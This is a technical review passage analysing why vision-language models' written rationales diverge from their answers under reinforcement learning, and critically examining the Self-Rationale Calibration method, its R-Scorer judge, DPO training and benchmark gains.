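However, these overall ratios don't show whether training reinforces inconsistency. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* points out that GRPO compares responses to the same question, so differences between questions cancel out. Inconsistent responses might be wrong more often only because they are more common on hard questions. Ruling this out requires comparing the rewards for inconsistent and consistent responses to the same question, which none of these studies reports. Inconsistency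 could also grow without this kind of reinforcement, if answers improve while rationales stay the same.

### Short answers in the training data

The reward may not be the only cause. Earlier in training, VLMs learn to follow instructions largely from visual questions with short answers and no rationales. Wu and colleagues, who developed Self-Rationale Calibration, suggest that this teaches the models spurious associations between questions and answers instead of how to reason from the image.

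This would explain how a model could have a direct route from image to answer before reinforcement learning begins. But Wu and colleagues support the idea with examples of poor rationales from LLaVA-1.5-7B, not with a comparison between models trained with and without short answers. The idea also cannot explain the growth in inconsistency by itself. Jia and colleagues found an inconsistency rate of only 5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B before GRPO, and the instruction data did not change after that. Written rationales in the training data do not guarantee consistency either, as the rates that Huang and colleagues measured before GRPO show.

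### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

GRPO usually includes a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically a copy from before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues argue that this penalty falls mainly on the rationale, which is much longer than the answer, and discourages the model from exploring more coherent reasoning. Changing a few answer tokens may then be the easiest way to earn more reward.

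They tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about the next action in a video. The accuracy column shows results on the hardest of their three test sets, and "updated reference" means a reference model that is gradually updated toward the model being trained.

| Version of the penalty | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| Updated reference, correct responses only | 61.7% | 49.2% |
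| The same, with separate penalties for rationale and answer | 76.8% | 47.5% |
| None | 70.0% | 51.3% |

Removing the penalty raised consistency by 12 points, so the penalty seems to contribute to inconsistency. But 30% of responses were still inconsistent without it, so most of the problem remains unexplained. Kancheti and colleagues also saw inconsistency more than triple with a small penalty coefficient (0.001 in their main text, 0.01 in their list of settings).

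Penalizing the rationale and the answer separately raised consistency 15 points above the closest comparison, and above the level reached with no penalty. This suggests that how the penalty treats the rationale and the answer matters more than whether there is a penalty. A separate penalty on the answer may keep the model close to the reference model's way of getting from a rationale to an answer, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. The separate penalties also did not bring the accuracy gains that removing the penalty did.

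### Questions that need no written reasoning

Training on correct answers does little to make a model use its rationale if it answers better without one. Kancheti and colleagues found that the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored an average of 64.2% on their spatial benchmarks when it answered directly and 59.7% when they asked it to reason step by step. Direct answers were better on all seven benchmarks. After fine-tuning and 1,000 steps of GRPO, the model that wrote rationales scored 65.2%, only one point above the original model's direct answers. Much of the gain during reinforcement learning may therefore have restored accuracy that the model lost when it started writing rationales. Relying less on those rationales would be one way to restore it.

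Other studies also found that written reasoning can be unnecessary or harmful on visual tasks:

- *Think or Not?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on AITZ, a set of smartphone navigation tasks. In 52.1% of cases the answer was still correct without a rationale, and in another 14.5% it was correct only without one.
- *Perception-R1* (2025) added written thinking during both training and testing, and performance fell on all four perception tasks.
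- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks*, rewarded a model for thinking more, which could help on complicated tasks but hurt on simple ones.

Cao and colleagues found that spatial questions, which test simple perception, generally had the lowest inconsistency rates. This is evidence against unnecessary reasoning as the main cause of inconsistency, because simple perception questions would then have the highest rates. A likely reason for the low rates is that the rationale and the direct route both lead to the correct answer on an easy question, so there is no visible mismatch even if the model ignores its rationale. On a harder question, the rationale is more likely to go wrong, which makes the disconnection visible. A low inconsistency rate on easy questions therefore doesn't show that the model uses its rationales.

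The best test of this explanation is training on questions that are hard to answer without written work. Jia and colleagues used answer-only GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on GSM8K, a set of text-only arithmetic word problems, and then tested it on the same five visual benchmarks as before. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.0%, and the inconsistency rate fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. Rewarding only correct answers therefore does not always make rationales less consistent with answers.

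In the training logs, the judge flagged at most 0.4% of sampled responses as mismatched during arithmetic training, but between 6.2% and 10.8% during training on images. A model that skips the calculation in an arithmetic problem will rarely guess the right number, so GRPO had almost no mismatched responses to reinforce. This may be why rationales and answers stayed consistent in arithmetic training. Jia and colleagues caution that the two datasets differ in more than the presence of images, so the comparison can't isolate which difference was responsible.

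## How Self-Rationale Calibration works

Unlike answer-only reinforcement learning, the Self-Rationale Calibration (SRC) of Wu and colleagues takes the quality of the rationale into account. Its premise is that the responses a model could give to a question already include better and worse pairs of rationale and answer, so the model can learn from comparisons among them. The procedure has five steps:

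1. Fine-tune the model to write a rationale before each answer.
2. Have it generate up to six different responses to each training question.
3. Have a scoring model compare these responses in pairs.
4. Combine the scores with the probability that the model itself gave each response, and select the best and worst responses.
5. Use DPO to train the model to prefer the best response to the worst, then return to step 2 with the updated model.

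"Calibration" usually means matching a model's stated confidence to how often it is right, as in Xiao, Xu and Gan's *VL-Calibration*. In SRC, it means adjusting rationales and answers to fit each other. The procedure does not ensure that a model reporting 80% confidence is right 80% of the time.

Much of SRC's design resembles the method in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024). They also had a model generate responses sentence by sentence, picked the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones, and repeated DPO over several rounds. They "calibrated" the model's own probability for each sentence by combining it with a measure of how well the sentence matched the image. SRC adds a separate test of whether a rationale supports an answer.

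### Teaching the model to write rationales

Wu and colleagues started with about 57,000 questions from public datasets, covering everyday images, charts, and mathematics and science. They gave each question and its correct answer to Qwen2-VL-72B, a larger VLM, which wrote a rationale leading to that answer. *STaR* (2022), an earlier method for text-only models, also generates rationales from known answers. The model first tries to solve a set of problems, then receives the correct answers to the ones it got wrong and writes rationales for them. *STaR* reports that poor rationales are common when guessing often succeeds, as with yes-or-no questions, and describes filtering them out as an open problem.

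SRC used a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, to filter out rationales that did not lead to the answer, leaving about 43,000 examples. The filter checked consistency but could not test groundedness without the image. Rationales written to fit a known answer can easily be consistent with it but not grounded in the image, as Lee and colleagues found with their training data.

The filter also missed some inconsistent rationales. One example that Wu and colleagues print is a geometry question about a triangle and a pentagon. The rationale concludes that $x = 180 - 108$, which is 72, but the answer is 132.

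Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-Next-8B, on about 20,000 of the examples. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They wanted to change the format of the responses without changing much of the models' knowledge. The new format puts the rationale after "Thinking:" and the answer after "Output:". These plain-word labels worked better than bracketed tags, which made LLaVA-1.5-7B less accurate than it had been before fine-tuning.

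Learning from a larger model is risky because the larger model may describe details that the smaller one cannot make out. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on image descriptions from the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B. The model then made more errors about which objects were present, and more still as the researchers raised the number of descriptions from 2,500 to 10,000. They conclude that the smaller model had learned to guess. The risk may be lower in SRC, whose rationales are short and mention mainly what the question requires, but Wu and colleagues did not measure groundedness after this stage.

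### Generating and checking the candidates

The fine-tuned model, which Wu and colleagues call the seed model, then answers about 12,000 further questions from the same pool. To get several responses to each, they use a beam search that extends a few partial responses by a whole sentence at each step, instead of the usual single token. The search starts from five alternative first sentences and randomly samples two at each later level. A penalty discourages near-duplicates.

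If the search finds more than six responses, Wu and colleagues keep the six that differ most in meaning, which they measure with sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text means). These six are not necessarily the most probable responses, but their variety should make it easier to find a clear best and worst.

The scoring model reads only text, so it needs another source of information about the image. A language model writes three questions about visual details in each rationale, and the seed model answers them from the image. If a rationale mentions a red cup behind the teapot, one question might be "Is there a red cup in the picture?" The scoring model receives these factual checks along with the response.

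When questioned, a model can sometimes recognize an error that it made when writing freely. Chen, Yang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs, then asked it whether each nonexistent object it had mentioned was in the photograph. Deleting the objects for which it answered "no" reduced the share of descriptions with a nonexistent object from 49% to 36%. However, they asked only about absent objects, so a model that always answered "no" would have got a perfect result. The experiment doesn't show how often such checks would reject a true detail.

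### Scoring pairs of responses

For each comparison, the scoring model receives the question, the correct answer, two responses and their factual checks. It writes a one-sentence assessment and gives a score from −5 to 5, which is positive if the first response is better. The prompt gives top priority to whether the response's answer matches the correct one. The other two criteria are whether the rationale contradicts the facts of the image and whether it supports the answer.

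Consistency is therefore one of the criteria, but not the most important. Under these instructions, a response with a rationale that supports three cups but the correct answer "4" should rank above one with a rationale that correctly supports four cups but the answer "3". In that comparison, SRC favors the same response as answer-only reinforcement learning. The two methods differ when both responses give the same answer, because SRC can then favor the one with the better rationale.

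Judge models often favor a response because of its position. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini compare pairs of good responses 50 times each, and it usually chose the first response on 21 of 29 tasks. Wu and colleagues noticed that order affected their scores too, so they score every pair in both orders. With $N$ candidates, this requires $N(N-1)$ scores, or 30 for six candidates. The winning score of candidate $i$ is

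$$w_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(M_{i,j} - M_{j,i}\right)$$

where $M_{i,j}$ is the score when candidate $i$ comes first and candidate $j$ second. Suppose the scoring model considers $i$ better than $j$ by $d$ points, but adds $b$ points to whichever response comes first. Then $M_{i,j} = d + b$ and $M_{j,i} = -d + b$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $2d$, so the bonus cancels out. It cancels only if it is the same in both orders, and a score that has already reached 5 leaves no room for it.

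Wu and colleagues also tried counting how many comparisons each candidate won, but summing the scores worked better. Counting wins gives a narrow win the same weight as a decisive one.

### Adding the model's own confidence

Candidates of similar quality can receive nearly neutral scores, and the scoring model may have biases that swapping the order does not remove. Wu and colleagues therefore also consider how probable the model found each response. They define the confidence of candidate $i$ as

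$$p_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} P(s_t \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the image and question, $s_t$ is the $t$-th sentence of the response, and $T_i$ is the number of sentences. Each factor is the probability of a sentence given everything before it.

This product favors short responses because every factor is at most 1, so each added sentence can only lower the product or leave it unchanged. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) notes that the joint probability of a response falls exponentially with length, and divides the log probability by the number of tokens to make responses of different lengths comparable. The SRC formula has no such correction.

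A preference for short responses is not always harmful. On mathematical problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that length alone was a competitive signal of whether a model's reasoning was wrong, and that correcting for length made some confidence measures less useful. But the bias is a concern for a method meant to improve rationales, because a model can shorten a rationale by leaving out evidence.

The winning score and the confidence have very different scales, so Wu and colleagues replace both with ranks. For a set of values $z_1, \ldots, z_N$, which can be the winning scores or the confidences, they define

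$$R(z_i) = \frac{\text{rank}(z_i)}{N}$$

and then combine the two ranks:

$$\tilde{w}_i = \alpha R(w_i) + (1 - \alpha) R(p_i)$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the scoring model gets relative to the model's own confidence. The candidate with the highest $\tilde{w}_i$ becomes the preferred response, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response.

These definitions conflict as printed. Wu and colleagues give rank 1 to the largest value, so with six candidates the best would get $R = 1/6$ and the worst $R = 1$, and selecting the highest $\tilde{w}_i$ would select the worst candidate. But they also write that a higher $\tilde{w}_i$ means a better candidate, so they evidently intended the opposite order, with rank 1 for the smallest value and rank $N$ for the largest. The example below uses that order.

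### An example with three candidates

Suppose the seed model produces three responses to the question about the kitchen table, where the correct answer is four:

| Candidate | Rationale | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three white cups stand in front of the teapot. A blue cup stands behind it. That makes four. | 4 |
| 2 | Two white cups stand in front of the teapot. A blue cup stands behind it. That makes three. | 4 |
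| 3 | Three white cups stand in front of the teapot. That makes three. | 3 |

The scoring model compares each pair in both orders and produces this invented matrix, where the row is the response shown first and the column is the response shown second:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 & 5 \\ -1 & 0 & 3 \\ -3 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Candidate 1 beats candidate 2 by three points when it comes first, but by only one when it comes second. The winning scores are

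$$w_1 = (3 - (-1)) + (5 - (-3)) = 12$$
$$w_2 = (-1 - 3) + (3 - (-1)) = 0$$
$$w_3 = (-3 - 5) + (-1 - 3) = -12$$

The next table adds invented sentence probabilities, counting the answer as a final sentence, and combines the ranks with $\alpha = 0.8$.

| Candidate | Sentence probabilities | $p_i$ | $R(p_i)$ | $R(w_i)$ | $\tilde{w}_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.043 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.93 |
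| 2 | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.003 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.090 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.47 |

Candidate 1 becomes the preferred response and candidate 3 the rejected one. If the rank order were used as printed, the combined scores would be 0.40, 0.73 and 0.87, and SRC would train the model to prefer the wrong answer.

Candidate 3 has the highest confidence only because it is shorter. The geometric mean of its sentence probabilities is 0.448, slightly below candidate 1's 0.456, so correcting for the number of sentences would have put candidate 1 first.

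The weight $\alpha$ can change which response the model learns to avoid. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the combined scores are 0.83, 0.50 and 0.67, so candidate 2 becomes the rejected response instead of candidate 3. Candidate 2 contradicts its own rationale, so preferring candidate 1 to it teaches the model to be consistent and to count white cups. Rejecting candidate 3, which is wrong but perfectly consistent, would teach the model to look for the cup behind the teapot.

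Because the scoring model puts correct answers first, pairs of the second kind are probably common whenever the candidates disagree about the answer. SRC can then improve accuracy without making rationales more consistent with answers. Rationale quality matters most when all six candidates give the same answer.

### Preference tuning and repetition

The selected pairs go into the DPO loss introduced earlier. In round $t$, the model in training is $\pi_t$, and the reference model is $\pi_{t-1}$, the model from the previous round:

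$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_t(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_t(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the selected pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The seed model is $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The symbol $\sigma$ denotes the logistic function $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, as in the original DPO paper by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), *Direct Preference Optimization*. Wu and colleagues call $\sigma$ the log-sigmoid, but the logarithm is already in the formula.

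At the start of a round, $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{t-1}$ are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693. If training doubled the probability of candidate 1 and halved that of candidate 3, the loss on this pair would fall to about 0.626.

Candidates 1 and 3 begin with the same sentence. Its probability appears in both ratios and cancels out, so the training signal comes only from what follows, where one response mentions the blue cup and the other stops counting. DPO on a pair of responses can therefore be more precise than GRPO, which applies one advantage to every token of a response. But this cancellation happens only when the two responses share their opening words. Otherwise DPO also acts on whole responses, and if the preferred response contains a false statement, that statement gains probability too.

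The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall even if the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Wu and colleagues add a supervised fine-tuning loss with a weight of 0.02. If this loss is applied to the preferred responses, as is usual, it counteracts the drop by directly raising their probability.

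After each round, the updated model generates new candidates for the same questions, and the scoring and training are repeated. Wu and colleagues run three rounds. New candidates matter because the model's mistakes change. Once the model reliably finds the blue cup, it may stop producing responses like candidate 3, and the weakest response may instead be one whose rationale contradicts its answer.

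### How R-Scorer learned to score

Comparing every pair of six candidates in both orders for each of 12,000 questions takes 360,000 scores per round. Wu and colleagues found GPT-4o good enough for the task but too expensive at this scale, while open models with about 70 billion parameters were not good enough. They therefore trained R-Scorer, a text-only scoring model with 1.5 billion parameters, to imitate GPT-4o.

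R-Scorer is a Qwen2.5-1.5B model fine-tuned on examples scored by GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored about 20,000 pairs of responses from LLaVA-1.5, each in both orders, which gave 40,000 examples. The researchers then removed anomalies, such as pairs whose scores changed greatly when the order changed, and resampled the rest so that the scores roughly followed a normal distribution. This left 21,000 examples for fine-tuning. Like GPT-4o, R-Scorer writes a one-sentence assessment before its score.

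The training examples differ from the task that R-Scorer later performs. They contain no factual checks, which Wu and colleagues left out for efficiency, and they use different criteria. The training prompt still gives priority to the correct answer, but its second criterion is whether the rationale is close to a reference rationale, not whether it supports the answer. R-Scorer can learn about consistency indirectly, since a response that matches both parts of a consistent reference will also be consistent. But it may also learn to penalize a sound rationale that uses different reasoning from the reference.

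One printed training example shows how this can go wrong. The question is what color a traffic light is, and the correct answer is yellow. Both responses wrongly say that the red light is showing, but GPT-4o gives a score of −2, in favor of the second response, because that response's longer description of the lights is closer to the reference rationale.

The "self" in Self-Rationale Calibration applies mainly to the candidates and the factual checks, which the model in training produces. The correct answers come from labeled datasets, the first rationales come from a model about ten times larger, and the standard for judging them comes from GPT-4o.

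### Why the scorer compares pairs

Wu and colleagues compare responses with one another instead of using the simpler method of scoring each separately. They argue that rationales are too open-ended to score alone and that the quality of a rationale is easier to judge beside an alternative. They also found that when judge models scored responses from 0 to 5, many responses tied because GPT-4o-mini's scores clustered around 1 and 4, and GPT-4o's around 0 and 5.

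*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of multimodal judges, supports this choice. GPT-4V, the best judge in the study, agreed with people on 77.3% of pairs, excluding ties, but its scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.49 with human scores.

However, pairwise judges are easier to distract than judges that score each response separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, made responses that a judge had ranked lower more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This flipped the judge's preference in about 35% of the pairwise comparisons, but only about 9% of the time with separate scores. The pairwise results already combined both orders of the responses, so swapping the order, as SRC does, doesn't solve this problem.

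Pairwise judges also favor one response when both are equally good. When Tripathi and colleagues had four open models compare pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well, only 2% to 7% of the comparisons ended in a tie. When the same models scored each response separately, 85% to 93% of the pairs received equal scores. Some of the ties that Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid may therefore have been correct.

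SRC selects a best and a worst response for every question, even if all six are about equally good. Converting scores to ranks discards the margins, so a trivial difference can count as much in training as a large one. Summing ten scores for each candidate (five opponents in two orders) should reduce random errors, but it can't correct a consistent preference for a certain style. Requiring a minimum difference between the two responses would be a simple safeguard. Chen, Yang and colleagues do this in their own method when they compare alternative sentences.

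### Judging rationales without the image

R-Scorer never receives the image, but its assessments can read as if it did. In one printed case, the question is whether a cat is spotted, and both responses correctly answer "yes". R-Scorer scores the first response three points higher because the second "incorrectly" states that black patches cover much of the cat's body. R-Scorer either got this supposed error from the factual checks or the reference, or made it up.

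The factual checks also cover only what a rationale mentions. For candidate 3, they might include questions about whether there are white cups and whether the cups are in front of the teapot, and the seed model would correctly answer "yes" to both. A question about a cup behind the teapot would be unlikely. R-Scorer can still reject candidate 3 because it has the correct answer, four. But if a rationale overlooks something and the answer is still correct, neither the factual checks nor the correct answer would necessarily reveal the omission.

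Wu and colleagues chose a text-only scorer because Chen, Chen and colleagues had found multimodal models to be weak judges. In that study, however, the models were weak mainly at scoring responses one at a time and at ranking many at once. They were much better at comparing pairs, which is the task in SRC.

Another result from the same study is more favorable to Wu and colleagues. On a smaller sample without ties, GPT-4V agreed with people on 86.8% of pairs when it had no information about the image, and on 87.8% when it had a detailed written description. Much of what people prefer in a response is apparently visible in the text alone. That makes a text-only scorer practical for judging overall quality, but it is little evidence that the scorer can judge groundedness, because a judge can pick the response people prefer without detecting a false statement about the image.

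## What Self-Rationale Calibration was shown to improve

Wu and colleagues tested SRC mainly on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images, with 250 in each of six categories. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced MMStar in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* after finding that language models could answer many questions in older benchmarks without the image. They removed every question that more than two of eight language models answered correctly from the text alone, then chose the final set by hand. They report that random guessing gets 24.6% of the questions right.

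The other three benchmarks were ChartQA, which asks questions about charts; LLaVA-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended answers; and HallusionBench, which tests for errors caused by visual illusions and misleading expectations.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With SRC | LLaVA-Next-8B | With SRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 32.1 | 38.9 | 42.6 | 47.6 |
| ChartQA | 17.8 | 24.4 | 68.7 | 71.4 |
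| LLaVA-Bench | 61.8 | 65.5 | 64.1 | 67.4 |
| HallusionBench | 24.7 | 27.3 | 32.1 | 37.5 |

All eight scores rose. On MMStar's 1,500 questions, the gains of 6.8 and 5.0 points amount to about 102 and 75 more correct answers. The standard error of a difference between two MMStar scores is at most about 1.8 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain these gains.

Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored between 20.4% and 25.2%, close to guessing, in four of the six MMStar categories (fine-grained perception, logical reasoning, mathematics, and science and technology). SRC raised these scores to between 28.8% and 33.2%, which accounts for more than four fifths of the overall gain. LLaVA-Next-8B improved most in mathematics, from 29.6% to 39.6%. Its score fell only in reasoning about particular objects, by 2.4 points, or six questions.

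Both models were weak even for their time. GPT-4V scored 57.1% on MMStar in 2024, and *ReCoT* (2025) reports 59.9% for a model trained to correct itself. No one seems to have independently replicated SRC or tested it on newer models, so it is unclear whether stronger models would gain as much.

### Comparison with other preference-tuning methods

Wu and colleagues also compared SRC with six other methods that apply DPO to LLaVA-1.5-7B. On MMStar, SRC scored 38.9%, while the other methods scored between 32.2% and 33.7%. The method most similar to SRC, by Zhou and colleagues, scored 32.7%. SRC also scored highest on ChartQA and HallusionBench, though its lead on HallusionBench was only 0.2 points. Three of the six methods scored slightly higher than SRC on LLaVA-Bench, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the effect of SRC's response format on the grading model.

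The MMStar comparison is weaker evidence about preference tuning than it seems, because the other methods mostly learn from image descriptions, while SRC trains on questions with known answers, including questions about charts, mathematics and science. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on just SRC's questions and short answers gave 33.7%, as good as the best of the six other methods. Fine-tuning it on the rationales gave 34.7%, so SRC was ahead before its preference tuning began.

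Some of the training questions also resemble the test questions, though this doesn't mean that the models saw test questions during training. SRC's training pool includes 7,761 examples from ChartQA and 7,887 from AI2D, a set of questions about scientific diagrams. AI2D is one of the six benchmarks that Chen, Li and colleagues examined before they assembled MMStar.

### Which stage produced the gain

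Several of the experiments leave out one part of SRC. These are the overall MMStar scores:

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-Next-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| None, but with a prompt asking for a rationale | no rationales produced | 40.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the same data without rationales | 33.7 | 42.7 |
| Rationale fine-tuning | 34.7 | 42.6 |
| Calibration without rationale fine-tuning | 34.0 | 44.2 |
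| Rationale fine-tuning, then calibration | 38.9 | 47.6 |

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the questions and short answers added 1.6 points, the rationales another 1.0, and calibration 4.2. The gain from the rationales is about 15 questions, which is within sampling error. The first round of calibration raised the score from 34.7% to 36.5%, and the next two to 38.9%.

For LLaVA-Next-8B, the whole gain came from calibration, because rationale fine-tuning left its score unchanged. The model reached 47.6% after two rounds. Wu and colleagues ran three, so they evidently reported the best round. If they chose it by its MMStar score, the result is slightly optimistic.

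Writing a rationale did not help much by itself. Prompting LLaVA-Next-8B to think step by step raised its mathematics score by 6.0 points but lowered its overall score by 1.8. Fine-tuning it on short answers without rationales raised its mathematics score by 5.6 points. More than half of SRC's 10-point gain in mathematics was therefore achievable without trying to align rationales with answers.

### Scoring choices and response format

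Wu and colleagues compared ways of scoring the candidate responses by running one round of calibration on LLaVA-1.5-7B with each.

| Scoring method | MMStar |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 34.7 |
| R-Scorer, summed scores (the standard version) | 36.5 |
| The same, without factual checks | 35.2 |
| R-Scorer, counting wins | 35.4 |
| R-Scorer with 7 billion parameters, summed scores | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, summed scores | 36.3 |
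| Llama-3.1-70B, summed scores | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, scoring each response separately | 35.3 |

The standard version performs well, but most of the differences are too small to rank the methods. For example, R-Scorer leads Qwen2.5-72B by three questions. The test setup can matter as much as any of these choices, since LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 32.1% in Wu and colleagues' results but 30.3% on the benchmark's own leaderboard.

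Removing the factual checks had its clearest effect on fine-grained perception, where the score fell from 33.6% to 26.4%, a difference of 18 questions out of 250. This fits the idea that the checks reward rationales for describing the image correctly, but category scores vary a good deal between runs. For example, counting wins instead of summing scores lowered fine-grained perception to 20.8% and raised reasoning about particular objects from 40.8% to 48.0%.

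Wu and colleagues also varied the weight $\alpha$, which balances R-Scorer's score against the model's confidence. Giving R-Scorer more weight improved overall accuracy and raised the mathematics score from 26.4% to 32.4%. Using more training questions also helped, except in mathematics, where the score declined slightly.

The labels around the rationale had a surprisingly large effect on accuracy. After rationale fine-tuning alone, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 34.7% with "Thinking:" and "Output:", 34.2% with no labels, 31.3% with tags in square brackets and 29.4% with tags in angle brackets. The gap between the best and worst labels is 5.3 points, which is larger than the gain from calibration. Wu and colleagues suggest that special tags disrupt the model's normal way of generating text. Accuracy can therefore change this much without any deliberate change in the quality of the rationales.

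To check R-Scorer itself, Wu and colleagues collected 200 sets of scores in both orders and had people assess which model's scores better matched human preferences. R-Scorer won 81.6% of the time against the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, 57.6% against Llama-3.1-70B and 42.0% against GPT-4o, the model it learned to imitate. They call the last result comparable, but unless there were many ties, R-Scorer lost to GPT-4o about as clearly as it beat Llama. These win rates also concern preferences between whole responses, so they don't measure how well R-Scorer detects a rationale that fails to support its answer.

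### Semantic entropy

Besides accuracy, Wu and colleagues tracked semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's responses to the same question vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps. They sample several responses, group those that logically imply each other, and calculate

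$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x) \log P(C_i \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question and $P(C_i \mid x)$ is the probability that a response belongs to group $C_i$. In the simplest version, this probability is just the group's share of the sampled responses. Suppose a model answers the question about the kitchen table ten times. If all ten responses mean "four", the semantic entropy is 0. If eight mean "four" and two mean "three", it is 0.50, and with an even split it is 0.69.

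High semantic entropy is a useful warning sign that an answer may be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues averaged results over 30 combinations of text-only models and tasks, and found that a randomly chosen correct answer had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one about 79% of the time. They also point out that the measure misses errors a model makes consistently. For example, a model that always answers "three" has a semantic entropy of 0 even when the correct answer is something else.

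In SRC, semantic entropy was at first slightly higher than in the original models and then fell from round to round. Wu and colleagues describe this as "enhanced semantic consistency", but semantic entropy measures consistency between different responses to the same question, not whether the rationale and answer agree within a response. A model that gave a rationale for three cups and answered "4" every time would have a semantic entropy of 0 and an inconsistency rate of 100%.

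One would also expect this fall from the procedure itself. SRC partly favors responses that are already probable under the model, and each round of DPO strengthens that tendency, so the model should give fewer distinct responses whether or not their rationales improve.

### Three explanations for the gain

Wu and colleagues report no inconsistency or groundedness rate for any trained model, although they write in their summary for general readers that the improvements underscore "the importance of rationale-answer alignment". Their evidence that rationales came to fit answers better consists of selected examples. Higher accuracy does not establish that consistency improved, because Huang and colleagues found that answer-only reinforcement learning can raise accuracy while making rationales less consistent with answers.

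At least three things, alone or together, could have made the models more accurate: better agreement between rationale and answer, supervision by correct answers, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of larger ones.

The most obvious alternative explanation is supervision by correct answers. Because R-Scorer prioritizes correct answers, SRC will usually prefer a correct response to a wrong one when the candidates disagree. None of the ablations withholds the correct answer from the scoring model.

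In *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested preference tuning of this kind without scoring the rationales. They first fine-tuned a version of LLaVA-Next-8B on rationales from GPT-4o. They then sampled 32 responses per question, randomly paired correct responses with wrong ones, and applied DPO. Accuracy rose on seven of eight benchmarks, and the average rose from 74.4% to 75.3%.

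So correct answers alone can produce a gain, though a much smaller one than SRC's. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues started from a stronger model and used different benchmarks. The difference could mean that scoring rationales helps, or only that their model had less room to improve.

A model may also learn more about answers than about rationales from DPO on whole responses. *Reasoning Matters* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared an existing DPO method with a variant in which the preferred and rejected responses had the same rationale and differed only in the answer. The two did about equally well at reducing the share of image descriptions that mention an object not in the image. If SRC behaves similarly, much of what a model learns from its pairs would concern the answer. But describing images is a different task from answering questions, and SRC selects its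 pairs differently.

Distillation is harder to assess because larger models contribute at two stages, the first of which is rationale fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on about 193,000 GPT-4o rationales, average accuracy with written reasoning rose from 62.7% to 73.2%. SRC used only about a tenth as many examples. Its first stage added at most 2.6 points to LLaVA-1.5-7B and nothing to LLaVA-Next-8B, so this kind of distillation cannot directly explain most of the gain.

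In the second stage, calibration, R-Scorer passes on preferences it learned from GPT-4o. R-Scorer's training had no separate criterion for agreement, but it did as well as Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, two general models that Wu and colleagues used as scorers in its place. Either R-Scorer learned about agreement indirectly, or agreement mattered little to the result.

Agreement between rationale and answer also cannot explain why rationale training improved Zhang and colleagues' model from 65.5% to 69.7% when it answered directly, without a rationale. Training on rationales must therefore improve something else too, such as the model's visual perception or knowledge. Wu and colleagues did not test whether SRC models keep their gains when they answer directly.

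### The best case for better agreement

The strongest evidence for Wu and colleagues' reading is the experiment that skipped rationale fine-tuning. Without that fine-tuning, the models mostly give brief answers, so calibration has few rationales to compare. In this experiment, calibration added 1.9 points to LLaVA-1.5-7B and 1.6 to LLaVA-Next-8B. With rationale fine-tuning, it added 4.2 and 5.0 points. Scoring used the correct answers in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference unless they help more when the model writes rationales.

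However, the figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B is uncertain because its printed overall score without rationale fine-tuning is 34.0%, while the six category scores in the appendix average 35.7%. If the higher number is right, calibration added 3.6 points without rationales, almost as much as with them. For LLaVA-Next-8B, the printed score and the category average differ by only about 0.3 points, so the argument holds.

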